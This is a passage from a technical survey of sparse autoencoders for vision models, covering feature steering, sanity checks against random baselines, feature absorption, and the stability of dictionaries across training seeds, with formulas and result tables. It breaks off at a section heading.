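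Matryoshka SAEs order the dictionary's features and arrange them in nested groups. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and requires the first $m_i$ features to reconstruct the input on their own, for every $i$. Early features therefore have to be broadly useful, and later ones can add detail. This adds computation, because each training step needs a separate reconstruction for every size. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will return in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

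The choice of SAE version matters little for some purposes. Olson and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with a gated version, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and found little difference in how well a classifier could use the codes.

### Origins in the study of natural images

The idea of describing an input with a few elements from a learned dictionary predates deep vision networks. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions, orientations and scales. They modelled a small piece of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$, with weights $a_i$, and minimised

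$$E = \Big\lVert I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ penalises activity spread over many weights. One of the functions they tried, $S(x) = |x|$, is the L1 penalty that SAEs use now.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. Most of the patterns became small oriented edges, similar to the stimuli that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly. Principal component analysis, which does not optimize for sparsity, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field also built artificial images from known sparse elements, and their method recovered those elements even when they were not perpendicular to one another. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997),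 examined dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions, as in today's SAEs.

Olshausen and Field computed the code for each image by repeatedly adjusting the weights to find the best ones, so increasing the weight on one pattern could reduce the weight on others that overlapped it. An SAE's encoder instead produces the whole code in one step, which makes it fast enough for millions of activation vectors but less able to separate overlapping directions. The 1996 result also concerns pixels, so it makes a sparse description of images plausible but does not establish that CLIP's activations have one.

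### Editing a feature to test its effect

Images that activate a feature suggest what it represents, but not whether the network uses it. Stevens and colleagues test this by changing the feature's entry in the code:

1. Encode the activation vector $x$ and compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change one or more entries of the code, for example by setting one to zero.
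4. Decode the changed code into $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back, giving $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the network on $x'$ and compare the output with the original.

Adding the error back prevents flaws in the reconstruction from affecting the result. If only entry $i$ changes, from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the procedure reduces to

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Editing a feature is therefore the same as moving the activation vector along one direction, and the SAE's contribution is to choose the direction and supply the feature's current strength.

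In one experiment, researchers reduced a feature for blue feathers in CLIP's activations for a photograph of a blue jay. A classifier trained on these activations changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In another, they suppressed a sand feature in DINOv2's activations for every patch of an image. A linear classifier that labels each patch then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the rest of the scene hardly changed. These errors are what one would expect if the features mean what their names suggest. But the examples were hand-picked, and there is no success rate over many images.

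*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) counted such changes and got a much less favourable result. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the last feature layer of a convolutional network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma then chose eight features that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

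| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| blur the feature's region of the image | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| blur a random region of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| set the feature to zero at every position | 0.10 | 0% |

The features point to parts of the image that matter to the classifier, but removing any one of them from the activations had almost no effect, probably because the network spreads its evidence over several features. Blurring also destroys far more information than removing one feature does. The two studies are compatible, since a blue jay and a nutcracker may be unusually easy to confuse without colour. Still, Sharma's results make it risky to assume that a feature with clear top images controls the prediction.

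### Steering CLIP

Joseph and colleagues measured how often strengthening a single feature changes CLIP's output in a specific way. They replaced the feature's entry with a high value, 150, in all patches of an image and then compared the image's vector with the text vectors of 5,000 words. A softmax turned the similarities into probabilities. With $P$ for the probabilities before the change and $\tilde{P}$ for those after it, the steerability of feature $f$ is in effect

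$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{v} \big(\tilde{P}_{i,v} - P_{i,v}\big)^2 ,$$

an average over images $i$ of the squared changes for all words $v$. If probability was thinly spread at first and steering moves all of it to a single word, the score is close to 1. If it ends up evenly divided among $n$ words, the score is about $1/n$. Their threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to concentrating the probability on about ten words or fewer.

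Of 12,000 features sampled from a late layer, 1,322 (11%) passed this threshold. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features were steerable, as was a similar proportion of the network's own units. The score does not measure whether the promoted words are related, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can pass.

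Similar proportions of SAE features and layer units are steerable, so the SAE, with 49,152 features to the layer's 768 units, offers many more steerable directions. In a sample of a quarter of each, 12,288 features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and 192 units gave access to about 50. That is roughly one word for every 22 features, compared with one for every four units. Joseph and colleagues present the larger number of words as much better control over concepts, but the SAE's advantage is that it supplies more directions to try. To credit its training for this advantage, one would have to compare its features with an equally large set of other directions.

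Suppressing groups of features had practical uses. To remove the influence of misleading text in images, Joseph and colleagues selected features that became more active when they wrote a wrong class name on a photograph, then added others with similar directions. They set all 495 features to zero. The table shows accuracy on three collections of images with misleading text (RTA-100, PAINT and one by Materzyńska and colleagues), alongside results for an earlier defence that inserts a learned token before each class name.

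| Images | No defence | Features suppressed | Learned token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 54% | 79% | 83% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Another test used celebrity photographs in which hair colour is a misleading clue to gender. Suppressing features for blond hair raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, suppressing background features raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%. When Joseph and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on the celebrity photographs and 36.6% on Waterbirds. All these gains relied on labelled examples of the unwanted property to select which features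 to suppress.

### Image encoders, multimodal models and image generators

An SAE feature may be active for several ImageNet classes, and Olson and colleagues tested whether those classes form a sensible category. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, to find the smallest category containing all of a feature's classes. They calculated the fraction of that category's ImageNet classes for which the feature was active. For example, a feature active for three of the four classes in its category scores 0.75.

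Across the 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's 61,440 coordinates. That is clearly more than chance would produce, but only about one SAE feature in a thousand. Late layers had features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. A single stray class lowers a feature's score sharply.

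Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using either the original class-token vectors or the SAE codes, and tested both on unusual images. For DINOv2, the codes raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.4% on sketches and from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of difficult photographs, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the classes. Results for CLIP were also mixed, and the codes lowered an ordinary ResNet's accuracy on every test. Olson and colleagues say SAE features improve generalisation to new kinds of image, but their results support this only for some kinds.

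To steer the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers trained an SAE on its text encoder and strengthened one feature while the generator processed a prompt. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, compared the pictures made with and without the change and named the difference with a word such as "elderly" or "neon". By CLIP's measure, the steered images had an average similarity of 0.228 to the prompt with this word added and 0.216 to the original prompt, a small but statistically significant difference. Unsteered images had a similarity of 0.264 to the original prompt, so steering also moved the pictures away from what the user had asked for. A newer version of Stable Diffusion with three text encoders was much harder to steer.

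The evidence for LLaVA, a vision-language model, is only qualitative. Olson and colleagues asked it to define a concept, such as a clock, and separately to describe a photograph of one. Many of the same features were active in both cases, and they suggest that the model represents images and words in a shared way. However, they took the features from its written answers, so the overlap may partly reflect similar wording.

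### One dictionary for several networks

SAEs trained on different networks produce separate dictionaries, which makes the networks hard to compare. Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 by searching for matching features. CLIP had a feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature they found responded most strongly to lamps. They also found no DINOv2 equivalent for a CLIP feature that responded to both photographs and cartoons of crashes. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. This is plausible, but a concept missing from one SAE's dictionary may still be present in the network as a combination of features.

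Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train one dictionary for several networks at once. Each network $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and its own set of directions $D^{(i)}$, but all of them share the same list of 6,144 features. At each step, training picks one network at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ and uses the code to reconstruct the activations of every network:

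$$L = \sum_j \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \big\rVert .$$

For example, a code computed from SigLIP has to be good enough to reconstruct DINOv2's activations for the same images. This encourages feature 500 to have the same meaning in both models.

Thasarathan and colleagues applied the method to DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three. A feature could still respond to dogs in one network and to equally common cars in another, so they also counted how often all three networks activated a feature for the same input. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened in 50 to 80% of cases. The average was lower, at 27% of activations for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the transformer trained on labels.

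Features that were active together across networks more often also contributed more to the reconstructions, with a correlation of 0.63. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. Part of this correlation may be automatic, since a more frequently active feature has more chances to coincide across networks and adds more to the average reconstruction.

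Shared training also favours features that all the networks have. When the researchers compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained separately on each network, only 38% of the directions had a reasonably close match (a cosine above 0.5) for the transformer trained on labels, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. The unmatched directions could be common concepts that separate training misses, as the researchers suggest, or products of the joint objective.

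Some features were active only in DINOv2, including ones for converging lines, tilted views and the depth of a scene. This fits its training on different crops of the same image, but a later study found similar features in a SigLIP encoder.

### Medical scans

SAEs could be especially useful in medicine, where doctors have to justify their decisions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK on 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. They compared the general-purpose DINOv3 with BiomedParse, a network trained on biomedical images. The SAEs they selected had nested levels of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. As intended, a typical BiomedParse feature was active on more images in the smallest level (about 40,000) than in the outermost level (about 1,200).

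Ten features retained 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC for recognising anatomy and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate how well the features did, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the 0.907 that BiomedParse's full vectors scored. BiomedParse's ten features scored about 0.80, which is still substantial for so few features. An SAE trained on an untrained copy of BiomedParse never scored above 0.651, even though its reconstructions could be almost as accurate as those for the trained network.

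Wesp and colleagues then had a vision-language model describe 100 features of each network, using images that strongly activated them and data such as the type of scan. A separate run of the same model, given the same images and five descriptions, picked the right one for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, where guessing would give 20. They chose the 100 features that scored best on a measure of consistency, so the rest are probably harder to describe. The scans show only normal anatomy, so the study doesn't test whether SAEs find features for disease.

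### Naming features by steering

Captioning the images that most activate a feature, as Wesp and colleagues did, can confuse the feature with things that often appear beside it. If most photographs of thin branches in a collection also contain birds, the caption may mention a bird even though the feature responds to branches. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid these images altogether by using the language model that already reads the vision encoder's output:

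1. Give the vision-language model a plain white image.
2. At the layer where the SAE was trained, add the feature's direction to the activation vector at every position, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
3. Ask the model to describe what it sees.

The white image contains nothing to describe, so the model's answer should reflect the added direction. Captioning starts from the inputs that activate a feature, while steering shows how the feature affects the rest of the model. For the branch feature, captioning gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", and steering gave a description of intertwining branches with small, dark berries.

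Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on the encoders of Gemma 3, which uses a version of SigLIP, and InternVL3, using SAEs with 8,192 features for both. To score a description, they generated pictures from it and measured how reliably these activated the feature more than random photographs did. The table gives this score as an AUROC. For captioning, they added heatmaps to the top images. The combined method steers the encoder while showing it the top images.

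| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| captioning the top five images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| both combined | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone is clearly worse than captioning by this measure, but it adds information that the images lack. Its descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and adding random directions gave much worse results.

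The problem with captions was common among the 300 features for which steering had its largest advantage on another measure, the overlap between the described objects and the feature's heatmap. In each of the two models, captioning with heatmaps named an animal for 125 of these features where steering had described a background. Hiding every inactive patch reduced this number to 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3, so much of the confusion comes from showing the captioning model the whole scene. The error is presumably rarer among the other features, where steering had less of an advantage.

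Ferrando and colleagues also searched the descriptions and found features in Gemma 3's encoder for converging lines and for blurred backgrounds that suggest depth. These resemble the features that had seemed unique to DINOv2. They call the finding anecdotal, but it illustrates how a concept can seem to be missing from a network when it is only missing from one dictionary. Steering can't settle the question for DINOv2 in the same way, because the method needs a language model trained to take the encoder's activations as input.

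## Testing whether sparse features are real and meaningful

An SAE produces a dictionary from any collection of vectors, even one with no sparse features. A feature could therefore be a product of the SAE's training rather than something the network represents, even if the images that activate it most strongly look convincing. The most lenient tests check only whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. Stricter tests check whether SAEs recover planted features, whether trained SAEs outperform random ones, whether a feature responds when one attribute of an image changes, and whether it reappears when a second SAE is trained.

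### The monosemanticity score

The most favourable evidence comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. DINOv2 supplies a vector for each image, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$. With the feature's activations $a_n$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

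$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

Suppose that two photographs of koalas have a similarity of 0.8, and that each has a similarity of 0.1 with a photograph of a ruler. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.9 for the koalas and 0.1 for the ruler scores 0.68. A feature that responds equally to all three scores 0.33. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but a feature active on only a few images could then never score close to 1, as the best ones do.)

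In CLIP's "Large" version, the best original unit scored 0.01 at each of the five depths tested. When the SAE had no more features than the layer has units, its best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00. Picking the best of tens of thousands of features favors the SAE, but in the last layer about 90% of the features in the smallest SAE also beat the original units. Part of the gap between features and units probably comes from sparsity itself. An original unit takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an ordinary image has a weight near the middle of the range instead of zero. Almost every pair of images then counts toward the unit's score, which approaches the similarity of two arbitrary images.

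To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They asked 1,000 such questions, each answered by three of the 71 participants. The majority chose the higher-scoring feature in 79% of cases. This share rose from 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

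A steering experiment provides some evidence that the features also affect a model's output. Pach and colleagues gave the vision-language model LLaVA a white image, set one of 1,000 features to a high value and asked for a one-word description. Steering raised the average CLIP similarity between the word and the images that most activate the feature from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, photographs have an average similarity of 0.283 with their correct class name and 0.185 with a random one.

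### Recovering planted features

In real networks nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activation vectors from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each vector as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength. On average, 20 features were present at once. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, which nobody could do for a real network, and counted a planted feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

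When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and Matryoshka and JumpReLU (a design that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature) did about as badly. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered from these data, so the other designs had found different directions that also reconstructed the vectors fairly well.

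In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all activity, which helps to explain how an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct well. TopK's result also looks better than 43% suggests, because the most common 43% of features supply about 99% of the activity. If TopK missed only the rarest features, each one it missed was present in fewer than one vector in a thousand.

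This test shows that good reconstruction does not prove an SAE has found the true features. It is weaker evidence about how many features SAEs miss in vision networks, because the planted features occur independently, whereas features such as wheels and windows occur together. The test's 20 random directions in 100 dimensions also interfere with each other far more than the roughly eight directions that *Into the Rabbit Hull* used for each 768-number patch vector in DINOv2.

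### Comparison with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with three baselines in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. They used language models for this comparison, mainly Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates. The first baseline freezes the dictionary's directions and trains only the encoder. The second lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third freezes the encoder's weights, which largely determine what activates each feature, and trains the rest.

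To score interpretability, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature. Random guessing would score 0.50. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one whose directions had to stay near their starting values scored 0.87. The next table gives other results for the BatchTopK design. Probing measures how well a single feature can classify texts by a concept such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts.

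| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. But the margins on some measures are so small that a high score on them is weak evidence of a good dictionary.

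The baseline that came closest is also the least random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value $r$ can have the form $0.8r + 0.6u$, where training is free to set $u$ to any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 is still substantial alignment, and its encoder can learn when the feature should be active.

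Korznikov and colleagues test only one vision network, CLIP, and only by visual inspection. For four of its layers, they show images that activate features of trained SAEs and of SAEs with random weights. In two of the layers, some trained features look clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many in the other two are ambiguous. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs fail.

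### Splitting and absorption

An SAE that finds real directions may still divide concepts in ways that people would not. In feature splitting, several features share one concept. There might be separate features for terriers, hounds and sheepdogs, but none for dogs. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. If there is a separate "owl" feature, for instance, the "bird" feature might respond to every bird except owls.

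Sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose a network represents an owl as $b + o$, where $b$ stands for "bird", $o$ for what distinguishes owls from other birds, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with one feature for each needs two active entries of 1, with a total penalty of 2. If the owl feature instead points along $(b+o)/\sqrt2$, a single entry of about 1.41 reconstructs the same vector. This code has a lower penalty and fewer active features, so training favours it, and the "bird" feature stays at zero for owls. Someone reading the code could wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the owl as a bird.

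Splitting can make features more specific, but it cannot isolate every concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for SAEs with ReLU by treating concepts and features as sets of inputs. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features are all active cannot have dents or holes. If the vectors of some images without a concept lie between those of images with it, no finite group of features can all be active on exactly the images with the concept.

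### Matching features to annotated concepts

Because of splitting, a fair test has to let several features stand for one concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features with labels that people had given to photographs: 312 attributes of birds, such as the pattern of the belly, and 80 kinds of everyday object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. For each concept, the matching works as follows:

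1. Treat every feature as either on or off for each image.
2. Pick the feature that best matches the images with the concept.
3. Set aside the images that this feature covers and pick the feature that best matches the rest.
4. Continue until there are three features, or until another one would not improve the match. The group counts as on if any of its features is on.

The F1 score measures how well a feature matches a concept. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every missed image or false alarm. If a feature is on for $t$ images with the concept and $f$ without it, and misses $m$ images with the concept, then $F_1 = 2t/(2t + f + m)$. The table shows hypothetical examples for a collection with ten pictures of dogs.

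| Feature | Dogs covered | Other images | F1 for all dogs | F1 for the dogs A misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | – |
| B | the other 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| C | 5 of A's 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The procedure picks A and then B, which together score 0.95. Choosing the two features with the best individual scores would give A and C, but C adds nothing to A. Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant that puts more weight on avoiding false alarms when choosing each feature. Groups matched the annotations better than single features did for every SAE design, as expected if splitting is common.

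Klotz and colleagues first checked whether the scores could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed. Pach and colleagues did not design the monosemanticity score to rate whole SAEs, but this result makes a high average very weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. The untrained SAE also scored higher than the trained ones on another measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after encoding.

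### Changing one attribute of an image

A feature can seem to detect striped bellies when it actually responds to reeds, where birds with striped bellies tend to live. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single property. In 2,933 pairs, it changed one attribute of a bird, such as giving it a striped belly instead of a plain one. In another 2,534 pairs, it removed one kind of object from a scene. People checked all the object pairs, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged as doubtful. A later check suggests that about a tenth of the remaining bird pairs are faulty.

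Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in the on-or-off state of the features matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the same average for the removed one. The perturbation score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

If the features for "striped" switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, while those for "plain" switch off in 30% and on in 5%, the score is $0.35 - (-0.25) = 0.60$. The score was close to zero for the untrained SAE and for random activations, so it rules out many chance matches that a comparison with labels alone would accept.

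Larger dictionaries often did worse on the perturbation test. On the bird images, TopK's matching score rose until the SAE had 2,048 features, but its perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the object images, the perturbation scores of BatchTopK and TopK declined beyond roughly 512 to 1,024 features, although their matching scores did not. Matryoshka was an exception on the object images and had its best perturbation score at 2,048 features.

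A larger dictionary makes accidental matches between features and labels more likely, and the matching score of an untrained SAE does rise with its size. Klotz and colleagues subtract this score when comparing sizes, but a feature matched by accident still fails when the attribute changes. Splitting a concept across several features probably contributes to the decline too. If ten features share a concept, a group of three misses many of its examples. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20, half of the bird attributes used at least five features. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the limit of three rather than worse features. The largest of these dictionaries also has only a sixth as many features as the one Stevens and colleagues trained on CLIP, so the results do not identify a best size for SAEs in general.

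All the SAEs matched the labels much less closely than linear probes trained on the original vectors did. The vectors contain information about these attributes that the SAEs do not isolate in small groups of features. As with *Network Dissection*, a feature for something nobody annotated adds nothing to either score.

### Do the measures agree?

If the usual measures all captured interpretability, an SAE that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three vision networks and three sets of images. It also adapted the automatic interpretability score from language models. LLaVA describes each cell of a four-by-four grid over an image, and a language model uses these captions and the feature's activations to guess the concept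 the feature represents. The language model then predicts the feature's activations in new images from their captions, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction. All three pairs involved the proportion of active features, how closely the dictionary's directions resemble each other, and how they compare with real activation vectors. Two of the three correlations had the opposite sign than expected. For example, the sparsest SAEs had the most similar directions, whereas the linear representation hypothesis requires codes to be sparse and directions to be nearly perpendicular. The monosemanticity score and the automatic score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

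This result makes it risky to choose an SAE by any single measure, but it does not show that the measures would disagree for better SAEs. One of the three designs was barely sparse, with about half of all features active at a time. The monosemanticity scores, which ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, were also far below those of Pach and colleagues, and the sparsest design scored lowest. Dividing by the number of pairs instead of the total weight would produce this pattern, so the choice of formula may explain part of the disagreement.

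The evidence that the automatic score reflects human judgement is weak. Sixteen people did the same two tasks for two features, which they and the language model described as branches and water. Across the 14 images on which the features were active, the human and model scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). In a control experiment, shuffling the captions reduced the automatic score from 0.35 to about zero, which gives the score some support.

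### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a dictionary describes the network, training the SAE again from another random seed should give roughly the same directions. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that it often does not, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) recount in *Ablating Archetypes*. They paired each feature of one SAE with exactly one feature of the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity. For dictionaries of $m$ directions of length 1, the average similarity is

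$$\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} .$$

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs do, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that the studies differed in how many features were never active.

The same problem occurs in vision. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with four seeds and found an average similarity of about 0.5 between runs. They take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts remain and half are new. But the average could also be 0.5 because every direction matches one in the other run with a cosine similarity of 0.5, in which case hardly any concept would be preserved intact.

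Their remedy is to build the dictionary from real activation vectors. In an archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of vectors from the data:

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1 ,$$

where the rows of $A$ are activation vectors and the rows of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. With only the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the data, $(0.7, 0.3)$ is a possible direction, but $(1,-1)$ is not. Since this is restrictive, a relaxed version allows each direction to move a short distance $\delta$ away from such an average. Fel and colleagues report much more stable dictionaries, with reconstruction as good as that of leading SAEs for the relaxed version.

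Brzozowski and Chung trace the stability to how training begins. In practice, $A$ contains the centres of clusters in the data, and every run starts with these centres as its dictionary. The distance between two runs is therefore zero before training, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. To separate the effect of the starting dictionary from that of the archetypal constraint, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary. The table shows their results for DINOv2. The distance is 1 minus the average similarity.

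| SAE | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

Without the constraint, the runs agreed even more closely. In a language model, Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal SAEs from different random dictionaries. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. Both experiments are small. The vision one used only pictures of rabbits, following a demonstration by Fel and colleagues, and neither tried other settings. But they show that agreement between runs with the same starting point is not evidence that the data determine the dictionary. Archetypal directions may still be easier to interpret, because each is close to a mixture of real activation vectors.

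### Comparing features by their effects

Two features can point in nearly the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compares what happens when each is removed. Li trained five ordinary ReLU SAEs from different seeds on the same layer and paired their features by direction. Removing a feature from every patch changes the network's final output by $\delta$, and removing its partner changes it by $\delta'$. The pair passes if

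$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25 ,$$

with both sums taken over the same 500 images. A partner whose removal has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

Of 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12% passed in layer 6 of DINOv2 and 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP, both with 6,144 features. In layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% passed with 3,072 features. Li had designed the test on that layer with 6,144 features, and 41% passed there, so the smaller dictionary did better here too. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random directions and a trained encoder. No pairs passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the partners. The test separates trained dictionaries from random ones far more sharply than the scores that Korznikov and colleagues examined, but it measures whether features recur, not whether people can interpret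 them.

Pairs of features needed similar directions to pass, but similar directions were not enough. In the three main settings, every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both the dictionary directions and the encoder weights that determine when a feature is active. In layer 6 of DINOv2, however, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines this high still failed. Counting similar directions, as earlier studies did, can therefore overstate how many features return.

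Splitting does not seem to be the main reason for the failures. Li also tried to replace each feature with up to eight features from the other SAE, which should work if that SAE had divided the concept among them. In the smaller DINOv2 dictionary, this raised the number of successes from 1,790 to only 1,795. Using a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE raised it to 1,852.

Depending on the setting, between 50 and 368 of the 640 features tested had a counterpart with nearly the same effect in each of the other four SAEs. These features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, but a network can reliably use a pattern that people cannot recognise. Li tried to test whether a recurring feature would get the same name in each SAE, but the available object labels covered too few features to tell.

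## Whether concepts are directions, regions or curved surfaces

SAEs may also fall short because some concepts are not directions. Concept vectors and SAE features both treat a concept as a direction in latent space, with a larger value along it meaning more of the concept. This suits "striped" fairly well, but it is less clear that it suits hue, which runs in a circle, or "rabbit", which might be a bounded region with typical and less typical members.

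### What DINOv2's features respond to

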